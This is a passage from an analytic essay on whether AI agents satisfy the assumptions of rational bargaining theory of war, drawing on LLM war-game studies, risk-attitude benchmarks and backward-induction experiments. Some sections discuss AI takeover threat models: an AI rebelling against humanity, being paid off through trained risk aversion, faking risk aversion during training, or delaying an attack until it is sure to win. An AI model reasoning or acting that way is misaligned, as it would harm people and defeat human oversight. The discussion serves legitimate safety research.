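The games provide even less evidence about sunk-cost bias, the tendency to continue a failing course because of what one has already put into it. Payne found that models more often pressed on than recognized when to stop. But they often cited their reputation with other rivals, which could justify fighting on regardless of what they had already lost.

To test for reactive devaluation, researchers would have to keep the offer the same and change who makes it. They could easily adapt Jensen and colleagues' method of swapping countries within a scenario.

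### Are the models imitating stories or following the prompt?

Language models have learned from novels, histories and strategic theory, so a model in a nuclear crisis may write what a leader in a thriller would do next. Payne remarks that some of Gemini's statements could have come from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, a classic book on threats and coercion. He treats this as evidence that the models understand strategy, but it would be weaker evidence if they were repeating ideas from discussions of Schelling in their training data.

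The prompts also encouraged some of the behavior. They described one state's leader as unpredictable, and when Gemini played that leader, it often talked about the advantages of being unpredictable. In the scenarios about shifting power, the models reasoned in every game that they had to act before it was too late, but in at least one of these scenarios the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models choose repeatedly between attacking and waiting, and warns that their behavior reflects their training data and instructions and may not generalize to states.

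Prompts can't explain everything, though, because models given the same scenarios behaved differently in both Payne's games and Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. Payne also found that the three models' styles resembled those of earlier models from the same companies in a prisoner's dilemma tournament, where the OpenAI models were cooperative and Gemini was ruthless. Each company's training seems to produce tendencies that carry over from one game to another.

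It is less clear whether the models would do the same if they believed the weapons were real. In Trhlik and colleagues' surveys, models ranked world events more consistently than any other category, because outcomes such as nuclear war stayed at the extremes in every context. Payne's models still used nuclear weapons in most games, but they usually stopped short of all-out war. They may not have treated the simulated deaths as real. Or their stated preferences may have had little effect on their decisions, just as models' stated preferences had little effect on the quality of their essays in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

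If imitation is the explanation, that is only partly reassuring, since an agent that launches missiles because a story seems to call for it does as much damage as one that launches them to win. But imitation would make the agent's behavior depend on details that the bargaining theory ignores, such as whether its instructions read like a diplomatic cable or a war film. The percentages in these studies are therefore poor estimates of how often AI agents would escalate in real crises, but better evidence that the same model can be cautious in one setting and aggressive in another.

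### Some human biases may favor peace

Even if future AI agents have fewer human biases, they won't necessarily be more peaceful. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that two human biases, loss aversion and scope insensitivity (caring too little about differences in scale), could help AI developers reach agreements that prevent conflict between their systems. Both should make people more concerned with avoiding a catastrophe than with getting the larger share of a deal. The article predicts that AI systems will be less likely to have these biases.

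The running example shows how loss aversion can widen the bargaining range. Suppose A has 60 and B has 40 before the crisis, and each gives a loss twice the weight of an equal gain. War gives A a 60% chance of gaining 30 and a 40% chance of losing 70, which A values at 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 2 × 70 = −38. This is as bad as a certain loss of 19, so A will accept as little as 41 to avoid war, compared with 50 without loss aversion. B's minimum falls from 25 to 16. The bargaining range for A's share grows from 50–75 to 41–84.

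Giving losses extra weight in this way can never shrink the range, whatever each side thinks of as its own. The range disappeared in the earlier table on prospect theory because that calculation also included the tendency to gamble when losing. The effect of removing human biases therefore depends on which ones are removed. An AI agent that lacked loss aversion but still gambled when losing could be harder to keep at peace than a person.

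The argument about scope insensitivity is less convincing, because this bias can make war less or more likely depending on whether it applies to the prize or the damage. A leader who sees little difference between controlling one galaxy and controlling a thousand has little reason to risk a war for the other 999. But a leader who sees little difference between a million deaths and a hundred million will be too willing to risk the larger number.

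Current models may still have this bias. When Mazeika and colleagues measured how models value different quantities of the same thing, such as the number of lives saved in a country, a logarithmic curve often fitted very well. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. Center on Long-Term Risk's article acknowledges that its argument is weaker for AI systems that still have such biases, but says that AI systems will more likely than not be more sensitive to scale than people. One reason it gives is that an AI system might make its own goals more sensitive to scale to improve its bargaining position.

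## Risk attitudes and the size of the bargaining range

Fearon assumed that neither side in a dispute has a strong taste for gambling. An agent can break this assumption and still have consistent preferences, because the axioms of expected utility allow any attitude to risk. An AI agent could therefore be more rational than any human leader and still prefer war to every settlement that its rival would offer.

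### How a taste for risk removes the range

An agent's attitude to risk depends on how its utility grows with its share of the stake. If each extra bit adds less utility than the one before, the agent is risk-averse and prefers a sure half of the stake to a coin flip for all of it. If each extra bit adds the same utility, the agent is risk-neutral and values the two options equally. If each extra bit adds more, the agent is risk-seeking and prefers the coin flip.

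Suppose the stake in the running example is 1, and a share x is worth x^r. An agent is risk-averse if r is below 1, risk-neutral if r is 1, and risk-seeking if r is above 1. A still wins a war with probability 0.6, but war now lowers A's utility by 0.10 and B's by 0.15. Winning everything is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, so war is worth 0.6 − 0.10 = 0.50 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B, whatever r is. A therefore needs a share of at least 0.50^(1/r), and B needs at least 0.25^(1/r).

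| A's r | B's r | Least A accepts | Least B accepts | Bargaining range for A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.25 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | None |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.50 |

When both sides have the same r, the range disappears at about r = 1.44, where A needs 0.62 of the stake and B needs 0.38. An agent with r = 1.44 would need a sure 62% of a prize to give up a coin flip for all of it, which isn't an extreme taste for gambling.

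Risk-seeking is most dangerous between well-matched rivals, because a war between them has the most uncertain outcome. If A's chance of winning were 0.85 and both sides had r = 2, B would expect to gain nothing from war and would accept any offer, so both sides would accept any split that gave A between 0.87 and 1. For risk-neutral parties with these costs, the range would be equally wide whether A's chance of winning was 0.6 or 0.85.

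The last row of the table shows that a risk-averse side can avoid war with a risk-seeking one, but has to accept a smaller share. A gets between 0.25 and 0.50, compared with 0.50 to 0.75 when both sides are risk-neutral. An agent can therefore gain by being risk-seeking, or by convincing its rival that it is, as long as the rival is cautious enough to give way.

### Drawing lots instead of fighting

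Two risk-seekers can gamble without fighting by drawing lots for the whole stake, as Powell proposed for an indivisible throne. Each side values this lottery at exactly its own chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. Both sides would therefore prefer the lottery to war if it gives A a chance of winning between 0.50 and 0.75. This restores the original bargaining range, but as a range of chances rather than shares.

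As with the throne, the lottery works only if something holds the loser to the result. The parties also have to agree on the odds, which is difficult if their strength is secret. Clifton describes a deal in which one agent reveals its strength, and any secret technology behind it, on the condition that its rival accepts a lottery with odds that reflect that strength and commits not to use the secrets against the first agent.

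Risk-averse agents would rather divide the stake than hold a lottery for it. With r = 0.5 on both sides, a sure 60–40 split is worth 0.77 to A and 0.63 to B, while a lottery with the same odds is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B.

### What attitudes would AI agents have?

Much of the work on this question concerns a possible conflict between AIs and humanity. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources, which suggests it would want to take ours. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considers AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. An attack by such an AI is less likely to succeed, so the AI also has less reason to attack if it could cooperate instead. Whether it attacks depends on how much it values cooperation compared with winning and losing.

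An AI whose goal is linear in resources would be risk-neutral. If it values every paperclip equally and can always make twice as many with twice the resources, then a 50% chance of controlling the universe is worth as much to it as getting half the universe for certain. It would still have a bargaining range with humanity as wide as the total cost of war. But if failure would leave it little worse off than it already expects to be, humanity would have to concede nearly half of everything to avoid war at those odds.

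Shulman argues in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that most goals aren't like this, and that an AI would be risk-averse about resources under nearly all of them. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some limit. If the limit is low, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough. If reaching the limit would take the whole universe, it prefers the gamble.

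It is less obvious how an AI would treat risk if its limit were far beyond what the universe can hold. It might care mostly about a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more resources. It would want resources for physics experiments, but having twice as much of the universe probably wouldn't make it twice as likely to discover anything. So even this AI might be fairly risk-averse.

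The argument is plausible for goals that an agent can achieve bit by bit, but a limited goal can also make an agent gamble. Suppose A wants to build something that takes 0.8 of the stake, and any smaller share is useless to it. War is worth 0.50 to A, as before, and a risk-neutral B will concede at most 0.75. Since no share B would concede is of any use to A, A fights unless they can draw lots.

Training could produce a taste for risk even if the goal doesn't. Clifton warns that selecting agents for how well they do relative to their opponents can produce spite, which also narrows the bargaining range. Such selection can also reward gambling. Suppose a developer keeps only the best of ten agents. Nine take a sure 60 points, while the tenth takes a 40% chance of 100 and otherwise gets nothing. The gambler earns less on average but has a 40% chance of being kept, compared with 10% if it had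 taken the sure 60 like the others. If the developer instead removed only the worst agent, gambling would raise the tenth agent's chance of removal from 10% to 60%, so this would favor caution.

Language models may also pick up human risk attitudes from the text they learn from, though not necessarily to the same degree. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared the lottery choices of GPT-4o and o1-mini with those of real survey respondents. Both models were generally more risk-averse than the people they were supposed to imitate, and asking in Chinese instead of English changed their risk attitudes.

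### Measuring language models' attitudes

Newer models seem closer to risk-neutral. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to a gamble. They gave each model eleven choices, 50 times each, between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in an imaginary game and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. A risk-neutral model should switch to the sure amount at about 10 tokens.

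The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The researchers count 9.49 as perfectly risk-neutral, presumably because the sure amounts were whole numbers and a model that refuses 9 but accepts 10 switches halfway between the two.

GPT-4.1's answers correspond to r = 0.71. In the running example, two agents with this risk attitude would accept any share for A from 0.38 to 0.86, a range almost twice as wide as the one for risk-neutral agents. If attitudes to imaginary tokens carried over to war, the newer models would calculate expected values better but would have fewer settlements that both sides preferred to fighting.

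Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes affected the certainty equivalent. The table gives the size of the effect in tokens, so a higher number means a less stable model. The rewording column leaves out the most unusual fifth of the results.

| Model | Repeating the same prompt (standard deviation) | Rewording the prompt | Changing the order of the options | Showing the sure amounts together or separately |
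|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers think newer models are more stable because they more often choose the option with the higher expected value. GPT-5.6 Sol did this almost regardless of what the choice was about, even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar difference between models trained to reason and conversational models. Reasoning models were close to rational and were unaffected by whether a choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational and more sensitive to wording. Comparisons between open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference.

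But greater capability doesn't always make models risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models, and its choices depended more on their subject. Claude Opus 5.5 was so risk-averse that it very often refused to choose. Safety training could be part of the reason, but comparing different companies' models can't show this, because the models differ in many other ways.

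Risk attitudes also seem fairly stable across different kinds of task. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people tasks in flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. They asked participants to assess the danger before each decision, to distinguish models that underestimate danger from models that accept it. At a given level of perceived danger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its usual decision 99.7% of the time, and Grok 4, the least consistent model, did so 80.3% of the time.

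Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone but the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models differed from each other less than the people did.

This matters for bargaining because an agent's attitude to risk can be private information. In the running example, B needs only 0.06 of the stake if its r is 0.5, but 0.50 if its r is 2. If A has to guess B's r, it may offer too little. If models' attitudes are similar and stable across tasks, A could guess more accurately by watching how the same model behaves elsewhere. However, this would have badly misled A about Grok 4.

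These tests don't show how models would behave in a war. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even odds, so their results may not apply to a small chance of an enormous gain or loss. They also warn that choices between lotteries may not predict how agents act in more realistic settings. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline, and it is hard to predict that change from a preference for 10 tokens over a 50% chance of 20.

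### Should developers make agents risk-averse on purpose?

If developers can set an agent's attitude to risk through training, they could make peace easier. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, as a safeguard in case their goals conflict with ours. The target utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures its risk aversion. Utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only slightly more to the AI than a modest fortune. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't change as it gets richer.

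Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of giving it the universe and a 50% chance of leaving it with nothing. Humans offer it x dollars to cooperate, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance they will pay. Rebelling is worth 0.5 and cooperating is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), so the AI cooperates if x is at least about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI that trusted humans completely would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

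The offer can be small as long as the AI finds it credible. If the AI thought humans were only 49% likely to pay, no sum would be enough. The proposal partly solves a commitment problem, because humans can more easily convince an AI that they will pay a few hundred dollars than that they will hand over half the universe.

Developers also have a lot of room for error with α. With α at 0.000001, the AI would be almost risk-neutral about a gamble over $2,000, yet $3.94 million would still be enough to prevent the rebellion. If α is much too high, though, the AI may prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a 51% chance of earning $394.

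An AI with this utility function satisfies all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so nobody could exploit it through a cycle of trades like the one with the copper mine. It would also stay cautious even though gambles average out over many repetitions, because an agent with constant absolute risk aversion that rejects one such gamble also rejects a series of independent ones. Competition that favors consistent agents should therefore not eliminate this kind of risk aversion.

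Competition for better deals might not favor risk-averse agents. In the running example, a risk-neutral A needs 0.50 of the stake, but a risk-averse A with r = 0.5 needs only 0.25, and a rival that knows this can offer it less. Humans benefit when they are the rival, but a company or government whose AI bargains with other AIs would lose, and might prefer an agent that takes more risks.

Forethought responds to a related worry about usefulness by arguing that an AI can be cautious with its own money but bold with someone else's, as hedge fund traders are when their bonuses reward risk. This seems right, but it means that training an AI to be cautious about its own resources may do little to widen the bargaining range when it negotiates for a state. The range would then depend on the attitude to risk that the state pays the AI to adopt.

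### Does trained caution carry over to high stakes?

Developers can offer AIs real gambles over small sums, but they can't safely offer them a real chance to take over the world. The proposal therefore depends on whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* by training Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles. Before training, the model chose the safe option, which stands for cooperating with humans, 2.45% of the time when the stakes were astronomical. Training on worked examples raised this to about 65%, or 67% when some of the examples had tied answers. Training the model to prefer one answer over another raised it to only 46%.

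This is a large improvement, but an agent that rebelled in a third of such situations would not be safe. The model was also small, and it answered questions about imaginary money rather than facing a real opportunity.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to act like a character described in writing, with statements such as "I am risk-averse". They tested the models on formats not used in training, such as choosing through a software tool or seeing words like "likely" in place of numbers. The best versions of the two Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained with worked examples and similar methods. On the two Gemma models, these older methods did at least as well.

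As side effects of the training, all four models became more inclined to favor immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to computing time but only weakly to lives saved or to a user's money. An agent negotiating over a war would make decisions about other people's lives and property, where the training had less effect.

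In a LessWrong discussion also titled *Risk-averse AIs*, critics objected that a badly misaligned AI might not generalize its caution as the proposal requires. It might fake risk aversion during training, or become so wary of being noticed that it never accepts a deal. The proposal's defenders reply that risk aversion is simple enough for an AI to learn before it can fake it. That is possible, but the experiments so far can't test it because their models weren't trying to hide their goals.

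Another objection is that caution might only delay a rebellion. A risk-averse AI could accept payments until AIs were powerful enough to win easily, whereas a bolder one might attack early, fail, and give people clear evidence of the danger. Defenders of risk-averse AI answer that an early attack might succeed, and that humans could pay a cautious AI to reveal its goals. The critic agreed that risk-averse AIs would probably be preferable overall, but expected a failed attack to convince far more people than a paid confession.

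Neither side thinks payments would restrain an AI that was almost certain to win. With α at 0.01, an AI with a secure income worth $800 would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%, but a sufficiently powerful AI might be that confident. Salamon had noted the same limit, that no deal is possible once the chance of a successful escape exceeds the chance that humans will keep their promise.

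### Comparison with human leaders

Most people seem to be risk-averse about large gains. Salamon cites Posner's discussion of a choice between the certainty of a happy human life and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (a 1 followed by 100 zeros). Most people apparently prefer the human life. Forethought suggests that risk aversion is a large part of why people rarely try to take over the world.

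But national leaders may not be typical people. Many reached power through contests that only one person could win, which reward gambling just as keeping only the best of ten agents does. Fearon compared a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many leaders had been like this, though he thought Hitler might have been. Prospect theory suggests that a more common problem is ordinary leaders becoming risk-seeking when they think they are losing.

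So AI agents don't clearly meet Fearon's assumption better than people do. Most of the models in these tests were risk-neutral or risk-averse, but so are most people in most circumstances. However, developers can measure AI agents' attitudes to risk before giving them any power, and can change those attitudes at least partly through training, whereas a country can't retrain a reckless leader. But a developer who expects cautious rivals to give way could also train an agent to be reckless, so being able to set an agent's attitude to risk makes war less likely only if developers use it for that purpose.

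## Whether AI agents reason backward from the end of the game

The bargaining models also assume that each side uses backward induction, working through a crisis from its last step to its first. An agent with stable preferences and a known attitude to risk could still fail to do this, and most people do fail in some simple games.

### How backward induction defeats an empty threat

In the running example, suppose A and B currently split the stake 60–40. A can demand 70 and threaten war. B can concede or resist, and if B resists, A can attack or back down. Backing down lowers A's payoff by 5 because it damages A's reputation.

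| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no demand | 60 | 40 |
| A demands 70 and B concedes | 70 | 30 |
| A demands 70, B resists and A backs down | 55 | 40 |
| A demands 70, B resists and A attacks | 50 | 25 |

At the last step, A would back down, because that gets it 55 instead of 50. B can work this out, so it would resist and keep 40 rather than concede and get 30. A can work that out too, so it makes no demand.

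Nash equilibrium alone doesn't rule out a successful bluff. If B expects A to attack unless B concedes, B's best response is to concede, and A then loses nothing by planning to attack. Each plan is a best response to the other, even though A would never want to carry out its threat. Backward induction excludes this outcome because it requires a plan to be the best choice at every step, including steps the players don't expect to reach.

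If backing down reduced A's payoff by 15 instead of 5, A would get only 45 and would rather attack. B would then concede, since conceding gives it 30 and it expects 25 from war.

Backward induction prevents a crisis in this game, but it causes a war in the earlier four-period example, because A foresees that B will break their agreement once B is stronger. An agent that reasons this way disbelieves empty promises as well as empty threats, so we can't assume that agents who are better at it will fight less.

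### People and the centipede game

Economists have often studied backward induction with the centipede game. In one version, two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The pot starts at $5 and doubles with every pass, and whoever stops takes four-fifths of it. The first player can stop and get $4, or pass and let the second player choose between taking $8 and passing. If nobody stops in six turns, the first player gets $256 and the second gets $64.

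On the sixth turn, the second player should stop, because stopping pays her $128 and passing pays her $64. The first player should therefore stop on the fifth turn and take $64, since passing would leave him only $32. The same argument applies to every earlier turn, so the first player should take the $4 immediately.

Reasoning backward from the end of the centipede game leads a player to stop on the first turn, but few people do. In a 1992 experiment by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, about 5% of players stopped then. Palacios-Huerta and Volij tested highly ranked chess players in *Field centipedes* (2009), and 69% stopped on the first turn, including every Grandmaster. Only 3% of games between students ended that early, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the outcome depends on whether players are rational and think their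 opponents are too.

In *Checkmate*, Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) tried to repeat the experiment at two American chess tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9% of first players stopped immediately, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Chance can't explain the difference, since all 26 Grandmasters in the earlier study had stopped.

Levitt and colleagues also tested whether their players could reason backward. In a game called Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and the first to reach 100 wins. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, then 20, and so on. In 57% of pairs, a player found this strategy at the first opportunity. When players could add any number from 1 to 10, the winning totals became 1, 12, 23 and so on up to 89, and only 13% of pairs solved the game on the first move. Even expert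 players were much worse at backward induction when the pattern was less familiar.

Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version. Together they had ten chances to stop on the first turn of the centipede game, and they passed every time. They could reason backward, so they must have had another reason to pass.

One reason is that first players who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping. The two studies may disagree because chess players at one event expected each other to pass and those at the other expected each other to stop, in which case both groups responded sensibly. Some players also cared about their opponents' earnings. Of those who reached the sixth turn, 37% passed, though it cost them $64. One Grandmaster explained that he would have stopped against an enemy who would use the money to hurt him, but that he could trust a fellow player. Friendly games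 may therefore understate how readily people would strike first in a war.

### Language models in a repeated war game

Chupilkin tested language models in a game closer to war. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ends the game. An agent's best outcome is to attack while the other does nothing. The second best is for both to do nothing, the third is for both to attack, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks.

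GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four conditions, for a total of 320 games. In the baseline condition, the agents knew only that the number of periods was unknown. The other conditions added a third agent, let the agents send public messages, or told them that there would be exactly ten periods. Every game had a ten-period limit, so the last condition changed only what the agents knew.

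| Condition | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in period 1 | Average peaceful periods before a war | Wars in which more than one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65% | 51 of 52 | 0.02 | 27 of 52 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 59 of 65 | 0.48 | 51 of 65 |
| Public messages | 42.5% | 33 of 34 | 0.03 | 7 of 34 |
| Announced ten-period limit | 100% | 60 of 80 | 1.70 | 52 of 80 |

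In the baseline condition, 95% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with none of Claude Sonnet's. Once the agents knew the limit, every game ended in war, including all 20 of Claude Sonnet's.

Adding a third agent makes war more common partly because one more agent might attack. If each model's agents had attacked independently and as often as in the baseline, about 71% of three-agent games would have ended in war. The actual share was about ten percentage points higher, which suggests that the models also became more willing to attack.

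Messages between agents reduced war even though they weren't binding. In Fearon's model, talk has no effect because a weak party and a strong one would say the same thing. The agents in Chupilkin's experiment had no hidden strength to lie about. When nobody knows how long a game will last, peace and immediate war can both be equilibria, and talking can help agents settle on peace. One GPT-5 agent proposed that each side give one period's notice before attacking. Chupilkin didn't test messages in games with a known limit, so we can't tell whether talking would have prevented the wars in those games.

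### Did the models really reason backward?

The agents wrote down their reasoning before each choice. With a known limit on the number of periods, they used backward induction in 27.3% of these entries, compared with 1.2% in the baseline. In one entry, Gemini worked back from period 10 to period 1 and concluded that it should attack immediately. Chupilkin cautions that such text doesn't necessarily reveal how a model reached its decision.

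The timing of the wars fits the theory less well. If knowing the limit makes peace unravel completely, every war should begin in period 1, but 20 of the 80 began later, after almost seven peaceful periods on average. Knowing the limit raised the number of wars in period 1 only from 51 to 60, but raised the number of later wars from 1 to 20. Most of the additional wars therefore came after at least one peaceful period, although Chupilkin argues that the known limit often brought conflict forward. This pattern looks more like the behavior of people who cooperate until the end is near.

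Attacking in period 1 may not have been the right answer. In period 10, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. But whether to attack in period 9 depends on what each outcome is worth and whether the agents receive a payoff in every period. The prompt only ranked the outcomes, because Chupilkin wanted to avoid arbitrary numbers.

Suppose the agents do receive a payoff in every period, and the outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. An agent that attacks a peaceful opponent in period 9 gets 4, and the game ends. If both wait, each gets 3 in period 9 and 2 in period 10, when both attack, for a total of 5. Two rational agents could therefore keep the peace until the last period.

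If the outcomes are worth 3, 1, −1 and −3 instead, waiting in period 9 gives each agent 1 − 1 = 0, while attacking a peaceful opponent gives 3. The same comparison holds in every earlier period, so rational agents attack at the start.

Gemini's conclusion that immediate attack was the only solution is therefore correct for some payoffs and wrong for others. The model may have repeated a textbook argument about a similar game, the prisoner's dilemma, without checking whether it applied. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Chupilkin also used only one prompt for each condition, so a prompt with explicit payoffs might have produced quite different results.

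### Evidence from other games

If announcing a final round always made models reason backward, cooperation should also collapse in other games of known length. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Several were ten-round cooperation games in which backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round.

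Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time in each round through the ninth, and never in the tenth. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

Only GPT-5 Nano came close to the prediction, and it may not have reasoned backward, since an agent that considers each round separately would also defect every time. Gemini 3 Pro arguably played the most strategically. Many of the programs it played against repay cooperation with cooperation, and the best response to those programs is to defect only in the last round. The newest models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

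Weaker models seem to respond to whether a game has a fixed end without reasoning backward from that end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models in a game where players contribute to a shared pot. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end. When it did have one, they didn't stop contributing in the last round, even when the prompt identified it.

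Unfamiliar games test reasoning better than famous ones because models can't recall the answers. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier tests used famous games whose solutions appear thousands of times in training data. When the researchers generated new payoffs, models did much worse. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) also cites a study in which models kept playing the textbook strategy after a change in payoffs had made it wrong.

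Zhang and Sarkar therefore designed one new game and altered three familiar ones to measure how many steps of "I think that you think" a model can follow. In one game, each player asks for an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 if the request is exactly 2 less than the other player's. A player who ignores the opponent asks for 70. A player who expects the opponent to ask for 70 asks for 68, one who expects 68 asks for 66, and so on.

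When Zhang and Sarkar described to the models how deeply their opponent reasoned, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose correctly in 71% to 93% of trials in each game, with up to ten steps of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short. People rarely reason beyond about four steps.

The models often did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves. Even when those moves contained little noise, accuracy was 10% to 18% in an auction. It was below 3% in the game most similar to bargaining over a disputed stake, in which two players demand shares of 20 and lose out if their demands total more than 20.

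Players in these games move simultaneously, so the results don't test backward induction directly. But they suggest that models can follow a long chain of reasoning about an opponent they understand, but can fail to work out what kind of opponent they face. In a real crisis, A would have to judge for itself how many steps ahead B was thinking.

### What rational players should believe after a surprise

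Game theorists disagree about whether rational players have to follow backward induction, so more capable agents won't necessarily come closer to it, even if they make fewer of these mistakes.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that players reach the backward-induction outcome if they have common knowledge of rationality. Common knowledge of rationality means that all of them are rational, all know this, all know that the others know it, and so on without end.

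Philip Reny objected that players can't keep this common belief after a surprising move. Suppose the first player in the centipede game passes, which, according to the theory, a rational player would never do. If the second player decides that the first is irrational and likely to pass again, the best response is to pass too. A rational first player who expects this reaction has a good reason to pass, so passing doesn't prove irrationality.

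Reny's objection shows how strong an assumption common knowledge of rationality is, but it doesn't refute Aumann's theorem, which applies only when that assumption holds. Aumann conceded, in a passage that Levitt and colleagues quote, that most people would say "if this is rationality, they want none of it."

The same difficulty arises in the crisis game. If A demands 70 after all, B has to decide whether A has miscalculated or whether backing down would be worse for A than B thought. B can't settle this by backward induction. Ken Binmore and colleagues give another reason for doubt, that games usually simplify more complicated situations. A game may leave out good reasons a player has to depart from its solution. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove either problem.

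### How a little doubt sustains cooperation

Even players who reason backward perfectly may cooperate for a long time if they are uncertain about each other. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed this in 1982 for a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. If one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is the type who repays cooperation, the other may cooperate until near the end to preserve that belief, even if they are selfish.

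In the centipede game, even a small chance that the second player will always pass can make it worthwhile for the first player to pass. On the fifth turn, the first player gets $64 by stopping. Passing gives $256 if the second player always passes and $32 otherwise, so passing pays more on average if the chance is above 1 in 7.

A selfish second player can exploit this by sometimes passing on the fourth turn, which makes the first player think the second is more likely to be the cooperative type, who always passes. The first player anticipates this but can still gain by passing on the third turn if the chance of facing a cooperative type is above 1 in 49. The same reasoning lowers the threshold to 1 in 343 on the first turn, so a 1% chance is enough for a perfectly rational first player to pass on that turn instead of taking the $4.

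This suggests that cooperation among AI agents could depend on the mix of agents and not only on their reasoning ability. If some models are known to cooperate even in final rounds, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did, other agents have a selfish incentive to cooperate with any agent that might be one of those models. That incentive disappears if everyone knows that all agents are selfish and reason backward.

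It is hard to predict which mix will emerge, because cooperation doesn't consistently rise or fall with capability. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Which company trained a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than the model's size or generation.

### Agents that follow a policy chosen in advance

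Backward induction assumes that an agent will do whatever is best for it at each step once it gets there. Some decision theories reject this assumption. An agent that uses updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before the game began, even if another action would now be better for it.

In the crisis game, such an A might adopt the policy of demanding 70 and attacking if B resists. If B can predict this, it concedes, and A gets 70 instead of 60. If B resists anyway, A attacks and gets 50, although backing down would give it 55. A's threat is then real, even though it would be empty under backward induction and no device or program forces A to carry it out.

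The same kind of agent can also keep promises that an ordinary agent would break. In the four-period example, B could adopt a policy of accepting 40 in every period, even after it became stronger. If A could predict that B would stick to this policy, A wouldn't attack, which would prevent a war caused purely by a commitment problem.

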